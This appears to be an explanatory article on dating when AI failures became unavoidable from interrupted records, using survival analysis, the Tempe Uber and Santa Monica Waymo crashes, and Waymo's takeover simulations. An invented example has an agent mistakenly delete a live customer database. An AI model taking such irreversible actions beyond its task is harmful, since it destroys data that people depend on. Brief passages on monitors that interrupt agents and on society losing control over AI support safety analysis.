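# Estimating when AI failures became unavoidable from interrupted incident and near-miss records

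## What a point of no return is and why interrupted records hide it

In the study of accidents, the point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. It usually comes before the harm, sometimes by a fraction of a second and sometimes by years. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now drive cars and run commands on company computers, and their operators need to know how long they have to step in once something starts to go wrong.

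Most dangerous episodes with AI systems stop early, so records of past accidents and close calls are often incomplete. A safety driver grabs the wheel, a monitoring program shuts down an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps), or the log ends. The record covers only what happened before the interruption. Nobody observed the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

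### Recovery probability and the choice of response

Call the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end or interruption a trajectory. At any moment in a trajectory, a given response has some chance of still avoiding the harm. That chance is the recovery probability. The point of no return is the first moment from which no response in a stated set keeps the recovery probability above a stated threshold. Write V(r, s) for the recovery probability when response r begins at moment s, and ε for the threshold. Then:

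point of no return = the earliest t such that V(r, s) ≤ ε for every response r in the set and every moment s ≥ t

The chance of avoiding failure must stay below the threshold at all later moments because it can recover. A car sliding towards a wall may regain its grip, so a brief dip below the threshold should not count as a point of no return.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this form for agents that write software in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They set the threshold at 0.15 and require the upper confidence bound on the agent's chance of success, rather than the estimate itself, to stay at or below it for the rest of the run. The only response they consider is for the same agent to continue from a given step with its remaining budget of steps. Their point of no return therefore marks where that agent became unlikely to finish the task, though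 a human programmer who took over at the same step might still finish it.

An invented example shows how much the point of no return depends on the set and the threshold. A company asks an agent to delete a test database it no longer uses. At 13:00 the agent misreads a configuration file and mistakes the live customer database for the test one. At 14:00 it deletes the live database. At 18:00 a scheduled job overwrites the only backup. An engineer notices the problem at 09:00 the next day, and at 10:00 a clinic that depends on the data starts turning patients away.

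The point of no return depends on which responses are counted. The agent cannot reach the backups, so if the only response counted is the agent correcting itself, the point of no return is 14:00. Including an engineer who can restore the backup moves it to 18:00. If a data-recovery firm with a 40% chance of rebuilding the customers' deleted files overnight is also included, the answer depends on the odds required: it is still 18:00 if recovery must be more likely than not, but some hours later if a one-in-three chance is enough. The engineer could have restored the backup at any time that afternoon but had no reason to. If we count only responses that somebody would have started given what they knew at the time, the point of no return is 14:00 again.

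The first error, at 13:00, is separate from these events. It did no harm until the agent acted on it, and many errors never do any. Detection came fifteen hours after the engineer's last chance, and the harm came an hour after detection. An investigator who dated the point of no return by the alarm or the damage would place it far too late, and would tell the company to respond faster when the useful change was to keep the backup longer. If the engineer had looked at 17:00 and restored the data, the episode would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not because of an intervention, a barrier or luck.

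Whether an agent can recover depends on what it is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that continue the task, such as retrying, rolling back to an earlier state or making a new plan, from those that do not, such as halting or escalating. An agent may have a usable saved state but no permitted way to continue from it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an experiment on how recovery depends on the available responses. The experimenters take an agent that has failed repeatedly, copy its memory and working files, and start two runs from the same failed state. Both runs receive the same record of the failure, but only one may go back to an earlier point. Any systematic difference in how often the two recover comes from the combined effect of this extra option and the instruction that announces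 it.

### One episode, one type of harm, a whole society

So far, the trajectory has been a single run of a single system. People also speak of a point of no return for a type of harm, where the trajectory is the course of a whole industry or climate and the responses are policies. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) worked through a climate example in *The point of no return for climate action*. They defined the harm as a global temperature more than 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level in 2100. They built a model with random variation and ran it thousands of times. For each year in which serious emissions cuts might begin, they calculated the share of simulated futures that stayed below the limit.

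If the response is to raise the share of renewable energy by two percentage points a year, the point of no return for a 67% chance of staying under 2 degrees is 2035. Raising the share by five points a year moves it to 2045, and stopping all emissions at once, which the researchers treat as the physical limit, moves it to 2051. The date depends as much on the required chance of success as on the response. With the two-point policy, the point of no return is 2022 for a 95% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. On these figures, 2026 is four years past the point of no return by the stricter standard and fourteen years short of it by the looser one.

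The broadest use of "point of no return" concerns society's control over AI as a whole. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) draws on an earlier post's argument that forecasters should try to predict "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo argues that this day could come years before AI makes the world economy grow noticeably faster, for instance if an AI system or its owners persuade governments to ignore the people calling for safeguards. Kokotajlo compares this to European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850.

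Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and adds that the loss of influence would probably happen over an extended period. If influence declines gradually, the date of the point of no return depends on where one draws the line, just as 2022 and 2040 did, and "most of our ability" is only a rough threshold. The analogy does support a narrower point, that a visible indicator such as economic growth can lag far behind the loss of control. Statistics can add little here because there is only one trajectory and nobody can rerun it. Statisticians do have tools for studying single episodes, which occur in large numbers.

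### Censoring and hazard

The tools come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a death or a relapse. Their records have gaps too, because some patients are still healthy when a trial closes and others move away. Censoring means incomplete observation of when an event happened. Suppose an agent might leak a password. If the log stops before any leak, the record is right-censored, because any leak must have come later. If the first security check finds the password already public, the record is left-censored, because the leak came at some unknown earlier time. If Monday's check was clean and Tuesday's was not, the leak happened between the two checks, and the record is interval-censored. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* attributes interval censoring to monitoring at fixed intervals instead of continuously.

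Dropping censored cases makes the time to an event look shorter than it is, because longer times are more likely to run past the end of observation. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients whose true median time to the event was 25 years, with censoring hiding the event for about 31% of them. Excluding those patients gave a median of 22.1 years. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, gave 25.1.

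The method is based on the hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given step if the episode has not already ended. If n(k) trajectories are still going at step k and d(k) of them come to harm there, the estimated hazard is d(k)/n(k), and the estimated chance of getting through the step unharmed is 1 − d(k)/n(k). Multiplying these chances across all steps so far gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that no harm has happened yet. A censored trajectory counts in n(k) only for the steps at which it was still being observed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits published incidents with AI agents for the quantities needed to estimate a hazard.

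*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that standard survival methods work only if patients who drop out at a given time are as likely to have a later event as those who stay. When patients leave a trial because they are getting worse, this condition fails and the censoring is called informative. Interrupted AI episodes violate the condition almost by design, because a good monitor stops runs that look dangerous.

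### Endings that rule each other out

An ending that prevents the event of interest from happening is called a competing event. For example, a patient who dies will never need a replacement for an artificial hip, and an agent that finishes its task safely and exits will not delete a database during that task. Clark and colleagues list competing events as a form of censoring, and many medical researchers have done the same. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, object to this because a censored patient remains at risk after observation stops, whereas a patient who has had a competing event is permanently out of the group at risk.

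The right quantity when endings compete is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a given kind of ending has occurred by a given time, with the other endings also in play. It adds up, over the steps, the chance of still being in progress multiplied by the hazard of harm:

F(t) = S(0) × d(1)/n(1) + S(1) × d(2)/n(2) + … + S(t − 1) × d(t)/n(t)

Here S(k) is the probability that a trajectory has not ended in any way by the end of step k, and S(0) is 1.

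In an invented example, an operator starts 100 runs of an agent. Ten end in harm, 30 finish safely, and a monitor interrupts the other 60. Interruptions happen at the end of each hour.

| Hour | Runs in progress | Harm | Finished safely | Interrupted | Hazard of harm | Cumulative incidence of harm | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
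| 2 | 50 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 6% | 8% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 19.6% |

The cumulative incidence ends at 10%, matching the count of 10 harmful runs in 100. The last column shows the result of treating every ending other than harm as censoring and subtracting the Kaplan–Meier estimate from one. It ends at nearly twice the true figure. The gap opens in the later hours. In hour 3 the hazard is 10%, but only 20% of the runs get that far, so harm in that hour adds 2 percentage points to the cumulative incidence. The Kaplan–Meier calculation applies the same 10% to 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%, of the runs and adds 8.9 points. In effect, it assumes that the 72 runs that had already ended without harm, including 12 that had finished safely, were still going and faced the same hazard.

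Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the error is always an overstatement. As a share of the inflated figure, the overstatement equals the probability that a competing event came first in a case that would otherwise have reached the harm by then. In the table, that share is 49%. Errors in real data can be nearly as large. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplant patients in which the estimated five-year relapse risk was 0.515 when death was treated as censoring and 0.316 when it was treated as a competing event.

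### What the interrupted runs would have done

With its monitor switched on, this system causes harm in 10% of runs. To estimate how often the agent would cause harm if nobody interrupted it, we treat the 60 interrupted runs as censored, while safe completion is still a competing event. The first hour then contributes 5 percentage points, the second 0.90 × 6% = 5.4 and the third 0.72 × 10% = 7.2, for a total of 17.6%.

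Two cruder methods give estimates on either side of this figure: counting the 60 runs as harmless gives 10%, which is too low, and discarding them gives 10 in 40, or 25%, which is too high. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) describes the same two biases in the training of medical prediction models.

But the 17.6% holds only if the interrupted runs were no more dangerous than the ones the monitor left alone, and nothing in the table supports that assumption. Without it, the 60 interrupted runs might all have finished safely or all have ended in harm, so the rate of harm without interruption could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. More runs in the same proportions would not narrow this range, because 60% of them would still have unknown outcomes.

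A second invented example shows how informative censoring can make an agent look safer than it is. Of 200 runs, 100 are dangerous and 100 are safe. Half of the dangerous runs would fail if left alone, and the safe ones never fail, so the true failure rate without a monitor is 50 in 200, or 25%. A monitor stops 80 of the dangerous runs and none of the safe ones. Of the 20 dangerous runs that continue, 10 fail. An analyst who discards the stopped runs finds 10 failures in 120, or about 8%, which is a third of the true rate. If the monitor had instead stopped 80 runs at random, it would on average have left 60 dangerous and 60 safe runs, and 30 of them would have failed, giving the correct rate of 25%. The better the monitor is at picking out dangerous runs, the more the remaining runs understate the failure rate. Discarding runs understates the danger here but overstated it in the first example,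 if the interruptions there were uninformative, so there is no rule of thumb for correcting the number afterwards.

An analyst who also knew which runs were dangerous could correct the estimate in the second example. Of the 20 dangerous runs that continued, ten failed, so half of the 80 that were stopped, or 40, presumably would have failed too, which brings the total back to 50. This correction assumes that the monitor did not stop the worst of the dangerous runs first. Counts of how runs ended cannot confirm that assumption. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the corresponding assumption in medicine untestable, and a general proof shows that observed endings alone cannot reveal what interruption prevented.

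It is harder to determine when harm became unavoidable than whether it would have happened. A log can record the time of a command, an alarm, a shutdown or a crash, but not the point of no return, when the probability of recovery drops below a threshold. That probability depends on all the ways the episode might have continued, and at most one of them took place. A completed accident sets a latest possible time, because the point of no return cannot come after the harm. A successful rescue proves only that recovery was possible at that moment. The rescuer may have had a 95% chance of success, or a 10% chance and good luck, or may have stopped a run that was never going to cause harm, and the log would look the same in each case.

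A point of no return is harder to date than an ordinary censored event. If a relapse begins between two check-ups, the next scan shows it, but no later inspection of a wreck or a server shows when the last chance to prevent the failure passed. Aengenheyster and colleagues could date the point of no return for the climate because they had thousands of simulated futures to count. The real climate runs only once, and they expect people to recognise only in hindsight that it has crossed a threshold.

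## Two recorded self-driving collisions, in Tempe and Santa Monica

A good enough recording of a car crash sometimes lets us calculate when the crash became unavoidable. Stopping distance depends on speed and braking force, so if we know the car's speed up to impact, we can work out when it became too late to brake.

### What the Uber car recorded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the car's data to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline, and these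 are its main entries:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
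| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

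The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. The limits were 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) for deceleration, about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g), and 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) for jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up. Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms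 would make the car brake violently.

By this definition, an emergency began only once the software could no longer brake in time. Unless the emergency was a false alarm or a new path opened up, avoiding the collision then depended on the operator, but the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits at the end of that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard only to make the impact less severe.

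The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down about 6 seconds before impact and looking up again about 1 second before. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after.

### The last moment to brake

We can use the NTSB's data to calculate the latest moment at which braking would have stopped the car before the point of impact. This calculation, which is not in the NTSB's report, compares the car's remaining distance to that point with the distance it needed to stop.

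Take the moment when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.31 metres per second, and it slowed a little afterwards because it was approaching a planned right turn. Multiplying the average speed between each pair of entries in the table by the time between them, and adding up the results, gives 22.3 metres left to travel. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which is 9.02 m/s². For a speed v and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

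v² ÷ 2a = 19.31² ÷ (2 × 9.02) = 20.7 metres

Full braking at that moment would have stopped the car with 1.6 metres to spare. A tenth of a second later, the car had 20.3 metres left and needed 20.4 to stop. A responder that brakes at full force with no delay could therefore have prevented the collision until about 1.1 seconds before impact.

The deadline is earlier for a responder with weaker brakes or slower reactions. A jerk limit makes a large difference. At 5 m/s³, the car takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and its total stopping distance is:

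1.4v − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 + (v − 4.9)² ÷ 14

The first two terms give the distance covered while the braking builds up. The last term gives the distance covered at full permitted braking, after the car has lost 4.9 metres per second. At the car's speed 2.2 seconds before impact, the total is 41.4 metres, and the car had 41.9 metres left. The same method gives a deadline for each of these responses:

| Response | Latest moment to start, in seconds before impact |
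|---|---|
| Instant braking at 0.92 g | 1.1 |
| Instant braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² | 1.5 |
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 1.6 |
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 2.2 |
| A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 0.92 g | 2.6 to 2.7 |

The row with 20 m/s³ uses the jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The last row gives the deadline for someone to notice the pedestrian. It is 2.6 seconds if the car keeps slowing for its turn while that person reacts, and 2.7 seconds if it holds its speed.

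To stop in time within its own limits, the software had to start braking 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before it recognised an emergency. Removing the one-second delay would therefore not have let it stop in time. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within both limits, would only have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. With the later jerk limit, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The pedestrian died, and people are more likely to survive a slower impact, so the last chance to save her life may have come later than the last chance to avoid hitting her. Estimating when that chance passed would require an estimate of her chance of survival at each speed.

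The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped by applying full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, so this puts the latest moment to brake at 2.0 seconds before impact, nearly a second earlier than the calculation above. The NTSB also says that the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop, and it seems to have treated that stopping time as the warning the driver needed. But a car braking steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed. In 2.1 seconds it travels only as far as it otherwise would in about 1.05, so braking can begin much later. This correction strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act.

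That conclusion also depends on when a person could have seen the pedestrian. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour of the night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video, where she appears only about 2 seconds before impact. That would be too late for a driver who needs 2.6 seconds to stop. The investigators also calculated that nothing would have blocked the operator's view from the moment the software first detected her. Based on those findings, a driver who looked at the road ahead on leaving the bend would have had a little over a second to notice her and still stop in time.

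The calculation leaves out steering and assumes that the car had to stop. The pedestrian was walking across its lane, however, and might have got clear if the car had arrived later. Full braking from 1.0 second before impact would have delayed the car by about half a second, long enough for her to walk about 70 centimetres. The deadline for avoiding her may therefore have been later than the deadline for stopping.

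The distances are slightly uncertain too. The recorded speeds put the car 249 feet from the impact point 3.9 seconds before the crash, while the NTSB puts it at about 243 feet. This difference could move the deadlines by about a tenth of a second. Brakes also take a moment to build up force, so it is unclear whether the car could still have stopped when the software recognised the emergency.

### Rerunning the crash with other software

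The car in the Tempe crash came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and direction. The NTSB reports that the automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

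The 85% recovery rate in the simulation (17 out of 20 variations) may not be the probability of recovery on the night, because Volvo picked the variations to cover a range of possible movements. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The Uber car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. A physical test lends the result some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

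Uber ran its own simulation with a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In the simulation, it correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

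This result fits the table of deadlines, since braking that began 4 seconds before impact would have been early enough for every response listed there. The result is weaker evidence about the new software's general safety, because Uber knew how this crash had happened when it revised the program. Testing the new version on crashes that the engineers had not studied would better show how often it recognises pedestrians in time.

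### Waymo's attentive driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the child suddenly entering the road from behind a tall SUV. The car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

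Waymo's statement gives no timings or calculations for the 14 mph figure, so outsiders cannot check it as they can the Tempe figures. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the claim to Waymo's 2022 work comparing its cars with human drivers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the model from that work, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict").

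A NIEON simulation begins with the Waymo car driving as usual. When another road user does something surprising that could lead to a collision, a simulated human driver takes over. This driver starts with an expectation of what will happen and gives it up as contrary evidence builds up, so the response time varies with the situation. Human annotators mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete, and a statistical model fitted to real driving data converts that interval into a single response time. The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², or brakes and swerves. In Tempe, this style of braking would have had to begin about 1.4 seconds before impact, calculated by the same method as above.

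Scanlon and colleagues describe the reference driver as an always-attentive driver that "does not exist in the human population". They tested this simulated driver on 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It avoided 10 of the collisions, while Waymo's software avoided 12, mainly because the software responded sooner.

A small difference in response time could also explain the gap between 6 and 14 mph in Santa Monica. Suppose the Waymo car and the simulated human both braked as the NIEON model prescribes, from 17 mph and towards the same point of contact. A driver who started braking 4.1 metres away would hit the child at 6 mph, and one who started 2.1 metres away would hit the child at 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2 metres between those points in about a quarter of a second. This is an original calculation, and the real braking may have differed,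 but it shows how much the comparison depends on the model's estimate of when a human would react. Attentive drivers' reaction times vary, and a driver who reacted a quarter of a second sooner than the model would have done as well as the Waymo car.

### Whether the car should have been slower

Waymo's comparison starts with the simulated human in a car already travelling at 17 mph, so it leaves out what a careful person would have done earlier, while driving past the school. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their model tests only the emergency response and takes the Waymo car's earlier driving as given. In one of their simulated crashes, the model driver had a higher risk of serious injury than the real human driver. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, whereas the model driver started at the Waymo car's speed, which was at the limit, and did not slow down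 enough before impact.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is looking at the earlier period. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

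The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) also reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The car was driving at 17 mph, which was legal but 2 mph above the limit in that zone.

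The car might not have hit the child if it had been going 2 mph slower. For a given braking force, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. As the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking from the same place, a car would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph, which includes 15 mph. The calculation probably understates the benefit of the lower speed, because a slower car would also have travelled less far before its brakes came on.

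Whether the collision was unavoidable depends on when the analysis starts. If it starts when the child appeared, it covers only emergency responses. The Waymo car braked hard and still hit the child, so the point of no return for its response had apparently passed before the analysis began and is therefore left-censored. If the analysis starts a few seconds earlier, the possible responses include slowing down in advance. Slowing by 2 mph takes less than a second of gentle braking, so the collision may still have been avoidable until about a second before the hard braking began.

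At that moment, however, the car had no child to respond to, so it would have had to slow down because of the school, the time of day and the queue of vehicles. The figure of 15.9 mph also comes from hindsight, since the safe speed would have been lower if the child had stepped out a metre closer to the car. Almost any collision becomes avoidable if the analysis starts early enough. In Tempe, the analysis could start about five months before the crash, when Uber went from two operators in each car to one. To avoid choosing the starting point arbitrarily, investigators need a standard for what a careful driver would have done with the information available at the time.

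NIEON does not provide such a standard, although Waymo's own research suggests that the approach to a hazard matters a great deal. In simulations by Scanlon and colleagues, the Waymo car had to respond to somebody else's mistake in 36 potentially avoidable crashes. Ordinary cautious driving prevented 20 of these without any emergency manoeuvre, and emergency braking or steering prevented another 12. Scanlon and colleagues suggest adding a second reference model for how drivers avoid getting into danger.

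It is unclear whether that model would make Waymo look better or worse in Santa Monica. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. A typical driver might have been going faster than 17 mph and hit the child harder, while a cautious one going 15 mph might have stopped in time.

As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only its preliminary account from March, which made no finding on the cause. Its investigators have video from the car and a school surveillance camera. If the footage shows how far away the car was when the child first became visible, they could calculate the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time. NHTSA would still have to decide whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly.

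## How Waymo estimated the crashes its safety drivers prevented

The operator in Tempe took the wheel too late, so the car's data run all the way to the impact. Safety drivers usually take over in time, and the recording then shows human driving instead of what the software would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, tried to estimate what it would have done during a year of Waymo's test driving. They simulated the seconds after each takeover as if the driver had left the software in charge.

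Takeovers are a clear case of informative censoring. A driver who sees a truck roll past a stop sign takes over because of the truck, which ends the software's trajectory. As with the monitored agents, the better the drivers, the more the crash record understates how often the software would crash on its own. Waymo's drivers were probably very good. The company picked people with clean driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch the road and the software.

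### Continuing the drive after the takeover

The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a safety driver on board. They also include 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel, from January 2019 to September 2020.

For each takeover, the researchers loaded the car's position, orientation, speed, acceleration and sensor recordings into a simulator, then ran the software version the car had been using that day. Waymo's engineers had since learned from the same takeovers, so a newer version might have looked misleadingly good, as in Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash.

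The researchers then compared the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the simulated car never overlapped with another road user, they counted no contact. An overlap did not prove there would have been a collision, because the other people had been reacting to what the safety driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the car behind, still following its recorded path, hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

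When the paths overlapped, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a model. These models work much like the attentive-driver model that Waymo later applied to the Santa Monica collision. Waymo fitted them to data from real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the car and the other road user still collided, the researchers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

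Each model gives a single response to a given situation, although real people's reaction times vary. Each simulation counts as either a contact or no contact, even if a cyclist barely brushes against the car or misses it by a few centimetres. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning each outcome a probability instead, but chose the simpler method for transparency. In some cases, the researchers also had to judge how the person involved would have behaved. In one, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved, so in the simulation the oncoming car hits the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph.

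The procedure may also miss some collisions. The researchers used the behaviour models only where the paths overlapped, so the models could remove a contact but never add one. Some recorded paths may have missed the simulated car only because the other driver was reacting to the safety driver. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision without the takeover, for instance if another driver had been distracted at the wrong moment.

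Even a tiny rate of missed contacts in the simulation would matter, because drivers took over so often. Waymo counted any switch out of automated mode as a takeover, including routine ones, and reported that fewer than one in a thousand led to a simulated contact. If that rate applies to the 29 simulated contacts in the data, the drivers took over at least 29,000 times, or about once every 210 miles. If the simulation missed a contact in one of every thousand takeovers, at least 29 more contacts would have happened without the drivers' help.

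### Contact rates with and without the simulated events

The published total is 47 contacts, 18 of them actual and 29 simulated. In fact, 20 contacts took place on the road. Two of these came after a takeover, and the simulation suggested that they would have been somewhat worse without it, so the researchers counted them under their simulated outcomes. One of the 20 happened with no driver on board. Separating the two kinds of driving gives these rates:

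| Driving and method of counting | Contacts | Contacts per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board, contacts that happened | 19 | 3.1 |
| Safety driver on board, takeovers replaced by simulation | 46 | 7.5 |
| No driver on board | 1 | 15 |

By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, and the software alone would have had about 2.4 times as many as were recorded on the road. Most of the contacts were minor, such as pedestrians walking into a stationary car, and the researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. But the drivers seem to have made more difference in the worse cases. Seven contacts on trips with a safety driver were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those seven were simulated.

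The simulated contacts were also mostly of different types from the actual ones. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Of the 29 simulated contacts, only two were rear-end collisions, while 14 were angled collisions, typically at junctions, and nine were sideswipes. A driver can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do little about one coming from behind. Someone who read only the record of actual contacts would conclude that the main problem was being rear-ended.

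### Checking the simulation

Driving without a safety driver is the most direct test because nobody interrupts the software, but by 2020 Waymo had done too little of it to estimate the rate precisely. One contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with about 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also extended the period to September 2020 to include that contact, which raises the rate. Two million driverless miles with the 2019 software would have been more useful, since they would have produced about 15 contacts if the simulated rate was right and about six if the lower rate was.

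Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Waymo* that the company's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. But those miles come from several cities and include years of driving with later software, so they cannot show whether the simulations were right about the 2019 version.

An analyst could also test the simulator on episodes that nobody interrupted. The analyst would start it a few seconds before each real contact, and at random moments in ordinary driving, then compare the result with what happened. This would catch errors in the models of other road users. It would test the most important cases less well, because nearly all the uninterrupted contacts were rear-end collisions and most of the simulated contacts were not.

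### Why more miles cannot replace the simulation

Waymo would have needed simulation no matter how many takeovers it recorded. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) gives the underlying result, using the example of a laboratory animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has an age at which it would kill the animal if no other cause existed. The experimenter sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis proved that such records, however many, do not determine how long animals would live if only one of the causes were present.

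For a test car, the two "causes" are a crash and a takeover, and the unknown is when the car would crash if nobody took over. In this invented example, 100 test drives run into the same kind of hazard:

| Seconds after the hazard appears | Drives still under software control | Takeovers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 63 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 14 |

The other 28 drives pass the hazard safely. How many of the 100 would have crashed with no safety driver?

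Three kinds of driver could produce the same table, but each implies a different crash rate without takeovers. If the drivers took over at random, the interrupted drives would have gone like the others, with a 10% chance of crashing at two seconds and a one-in-three chance at four. The crash rate would then be 1 − (0.9 × ⅔), or 40%. If the drivers had perfect judgement and took over only when a crash was coming, all 51 interrupted drives would have crashed, and the rate would be 72%. If they were nervous and took over only when the software had the situation under control, none of those drives would have crashed, and the rate would be 21%.

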